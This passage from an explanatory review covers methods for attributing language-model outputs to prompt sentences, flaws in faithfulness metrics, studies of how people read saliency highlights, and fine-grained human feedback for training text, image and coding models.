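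Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, score whole sentences instead. The user selects a sentence of the response, and the software highlights the prompt sentences that influenced it. The method is for commercial models that return only text, so it can't use gradients or probabilities. A second network learns which prompt and response sentences belong together by comparing the model's real responses with mismatched ones. Rezaee and colleagues describe the results as observational, not causal. If two sentences of the email mention Tuesday, the software may not be able to identify which one the model used.

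### Deleting words from a prompt

A more direct test is to delete part of the prompt and measure how much less probable the response becomes. But deleting even one word can reverse a sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical. Removing "not" from "The food was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Removing "food" leaves a fragment unlike most of the training text, and covering part of an image causes a similar problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) warns that predictions for such fragments may not reflect how the model handled the original sentence.

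Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything the missing token could have been. If $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt and $p_{-i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ unknown, the score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p_{-i})}, \qquad \Pr(r \mid p_{-i}) = \sum_{v}\Pr(v \mid p_{-i})\,\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at position } i).$$

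The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the response "Paris" has a probability of 0.9. If "France" is 10% likely in that position and "Paris" has zero probability with any other word there, the average is 0.09 and the score is log 10 ≈ 2.3. But if an earlier sentence was about the French government, "France" might be 90% likely, which would raise the average to 0.81 and lower the score to about 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that the word is predictable from the rest of the prompt, not that the model didn't use it.

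### Influence through the model's own words

When a model works through a problem in writing, the prompt may affect the final sentence mostly through the sentences in between. Many methods for long outputs measure only the prompt's direct influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that also includes this indirect influence.

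Suppose the prompt says "Tom has 3 boxes" (P1), "Each box holds 4 apples" (P2) and "He eats 2 apples" (P3). The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" (R1), "12 − 2 = 10" (R2) and "Tom has 10 apples left" (R3). CAGE explains R3 in four steps:

1. Apply an ordinary attribution method to each sentence the model wrote, scoring every sentence before it, including the model's own.
2. Set negative scores to 0, then divide the rest by their total so that they add up to 1.
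3. Treat the scores as links in a graph that runs from earlier sentences to later ones.
4. Multiply the scores along each path from a prompt sentence to R3, and add up the paths.

The first two steps might give these scores:

| Sentence explained | P1 | P2 | P3 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| R3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

P1 influences R3 directly (0.2) and through R1 and R2 (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24), so its total influence is 0.44. P2's total is 0.24, and P3's is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A map of direct influence would highlight only P1, although P2 and P3 are also necessary to solve the problem.

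If $W$ is the matrix of scores, the totals are

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I - W)^{-1}.$$

Here $W$ contains the direct links, $W^2$ the paths with two links, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To measure faithfulness, they removed prompt sentences in order of importance and tracked how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat maps of direct influence in all 80 main comparisons. It improved scores by an average of 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two tasks, which involved repeating facts and answering questions about long texts. Some gains were substantial, such as a fall from 0.305 to 0.230 on a measure where lower is better, while others were as small as a fall from 0.185 to 0.184.

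The average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% reported in the paper's abstract come from another test. That test measured whether the maps spread credit evenly over the sentences needed to solve a maths problem, which is closer to plausibility than faithfulness. Its distractors read "Unrelated sentence", so they were easy to ignore.

Because CAGE makes the scores add up to 1, the prompt always gets full credit, even if the model mostly recalled the answer from its training. Setting negative scores to 0 also hides any sentence that counted against the output. But Walker and Ewetz found that relaxing either rule made the maps much less faithful. They present the graph as an abstraction that doesn't show the model's internal computation. Their tests also have the problem with deletion, because each removed sentence was replaced with a marker that normally ends a text.

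### When random scores look faithful

Huang and Chan found a different flaw in two measures of faithfulness, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both use each word's attribution score, from 0 to 1, as a probability. Soft-NS (for sufficiency) keeps each word with that probability and blanks out the rest. The attribution counts as more faithful if the model's output stays close to the original. Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness) removes each word with that probability, and the attribution counts as more faithful if the output changes a lot.

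A method that gives every word a score of 0.9 has an unfair advantage on both measures, because it keeps 90% of the text for Soft-NS and removes 90% for Soft-NC. On a set of film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS and Integrated Gradients got 0.089, so the random scores appeared more faithful.

The proposed correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the words, $\pi$. It raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each set of scores so that

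$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Suppose two methods score a two-word text and $\pi$ is 0.5. Scores of 0.64 and 0.04 become 0.8 and 0.2 when $\alpha$ = 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 become about 0.7 and 0.3 when $\alpha$ = 3.4. Both methods now keep one word on average, and the order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

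With the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models in the main experiments. But on comprehensiveness, one model's averages ranged only from 0.490 to 0.520, and random scores got 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were involved. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words badly.

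Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness score for both models. For one model, that result depended on a single dataset, without which several other methods would have had better averages. Walker and Ewetz's deletion tests remove the same number of sentences for each method, so they avoid the flaw in Soft-NS and Soft-NC.

### How people read highlighted words

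Irrelevant features of the text can also distort how people read a saliency map. Of those that Schuff and colleagues examined, only word length affected ratings of importance in all three of their studies, which used English reviews with random shading, German fact-checking with random shading, and English reviews with real Integrated Gradients scores. In the first English study, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. In German, which capitalises all nouns, capitalised words also seemed more important to readers.

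Some participants relied on their own opinions. One rated a red-shaded full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Others compared shades within a sentence, so the same shade could get a different rating beside darker words. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* also found that capitalisation and grammatical role affected ratings.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, by Pafla, Larson and Hancock, tested whether highlights help people check a model's answers. Participants read a short text, a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong by design. Some highlights came from BERT, an older language model, and covered the 15 highest-scoring words. Other people had made the rest, but all participants believed that the highlights came from an AI system.

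| Highlights | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |
| A version of layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| Only the answer | 71.7% |

These differences weren't statistically significant, and each group had only about 15 people, so the study can't show which highlights are best for accuracy. But participants rated human highlights clearly more helpful than Integrated Gradients, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, and took less time with them. Highlighting only the answer was about as popular as human highlights.

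Across all groups, including some that got written explanations, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. People who trusted the AI more did worse (correlation of −0.38), partly because half of the answers were wrong, which favored people who distrusted the AI. The researchers speculate that the unconvincing Integrated Gradients highlights made people check the text more carefully.

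They propose that readers have an *explanation confirmation bias*, meaning that readers judge highlights by whether they match the words they would have highlighted themselves. In one example, a model was asked which title Genghis Khan received posthumously and wrongly answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlights included "posthumously declared", so a reader looking for the word "posthumously" might accept the answer, although the right one, "Khagan", was earlier in the same sentence.

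The evidence for this bias is indirect. Participants rated human highlights as better than those from Integrated Gradients only when the answer was right, which suggests that participants agreed on which words to expect. The researchers also noticed the same bias in their own judgments of the machine highlights. But they didn't ask participants which words they would have highlighted, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

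### Marking the faulty part of an answer

People who guide a language model or image generator usually mark its output instead of its input. The mark shows where the output is wrong, but not which part of the input the model should have used.

In the usual form of training, people compare two complete answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model gets one reward at the end of each answer, which doesn't show whether the problem was a false sentence, a digression or something missing.

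In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. They trained a separate reward model to detect each kind. In one example, the first sentence of an answer wrongly says that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, and gets −0.5 for factuality. The second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there, and gets +0.5. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer −0.35, which would also discourage the correct sentence.

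The workers often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. Wu and colleagues therefore rewarded factual accuracy sentence by sentence and relevance clause by clause. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers. The resulting model made fewer errors of all three kinds than one trained on comparisons.

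A separate experiment on toxic language tested whether rewards work better when given after each sentence. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per text and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. No one marked these texts, and the same automatic scorer supplied the rewards and measured the results. The experiment therefore supports more precise rewards but doesn't test the quality of human marks.

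### Marking generated images

For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark problems in 18,000 generated images. The annotators clicked on anything implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and anything that didn't match the prompt. Each click marked a disc with a radius of a twentieth of the image's height. They also selected the words in the prompt that the image left out or got wrong, and rated the image from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Three people marked each image, and the researchers averaged the heatmaps made from their clicks.

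A network then learned to predict the ratings, words and heatmaps for new images. Its heatmaps correlated with people's at 0.56 for implausible regions, but at only 0.21 for regions that didn't match the prompt. It also found only about a third of the words that people had selected. Liang and colleagues suggest that people marked mismatches less consistently. If the prompt includes a cat and the image has none, annotators have no obvious place to click.

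To improve an image generator called Muse, the researchers had it make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. They kept the best image for a prompt if its predicted score was high enough, and trained Muse further on the images they kept. Six people then compared images from the old and new versions for 100 new prompts. They preferred the new version in 52% of comparisons and the old one in 17%, and saw little difference in the rest.

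This gain came from filtering by the predicted plausibility score, a single number per image, so it doesn't show that marking regions helped. Liang and colleagues used the heatmaps separately, to choose regions for Muse to redraw. Their examples look better after redrawing but can't show how often this works.

### Newer ways to learn from marks

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, use people's highlights to train a language model without a reward model. Annotators highlight passages they like or dislike and give reasons. The language model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time. The answers before and after each rewrite form a nearly identical pair, and training makes the model prefer the newer one.

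Annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two answers, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, to both compare and mark them. An answer had 4.7 disliked passages on average, so each answer produced several training pairs. Four people judged the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted their judgments into Elo ratings, as in chess.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
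| Comparisons of two answers | 1465 |
| First rewrite only | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points over training on comparisons means winning about 73% of the time, though plausible win rates range from just over 50% to about 80%. Most of the improvement came from pairing the original answer with the final rewrite, and the extra gain from using every step wasn't statistically significant.

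Agreement between annotators on exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might well accept marks that someone else had made. The researchers didn't test rewrites based on random marks or no marks. A model can often improve its answer when simply asked to try again, so part of the gain may not depend on what people marked. The experiment used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know whether the method would improve the most capable models.

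*The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies human marks to coding agents, which may handle many requests in one session. Human feedback labels each part of the agent's output as positive, neutral or negative. One training method uses these labels to vary how strongly the agent learns from each token, but this can't explicitly push it away from bad behaviour. A second method does so by calculating, for each marked span $S_k$,

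$$a_k = \sum_{t \in S_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} - z_{\text{ref}}.$$

The sum measures how much more probable the span's tokens $y_t$ are under the agent in training, $\pi_\theta$, than under a reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $z_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference point. Training raises $a_k$ for positive spans and lowers it for negative ones. Each span is the agent's whole response to one request, so a negative mark can also make good code in that response less likely.
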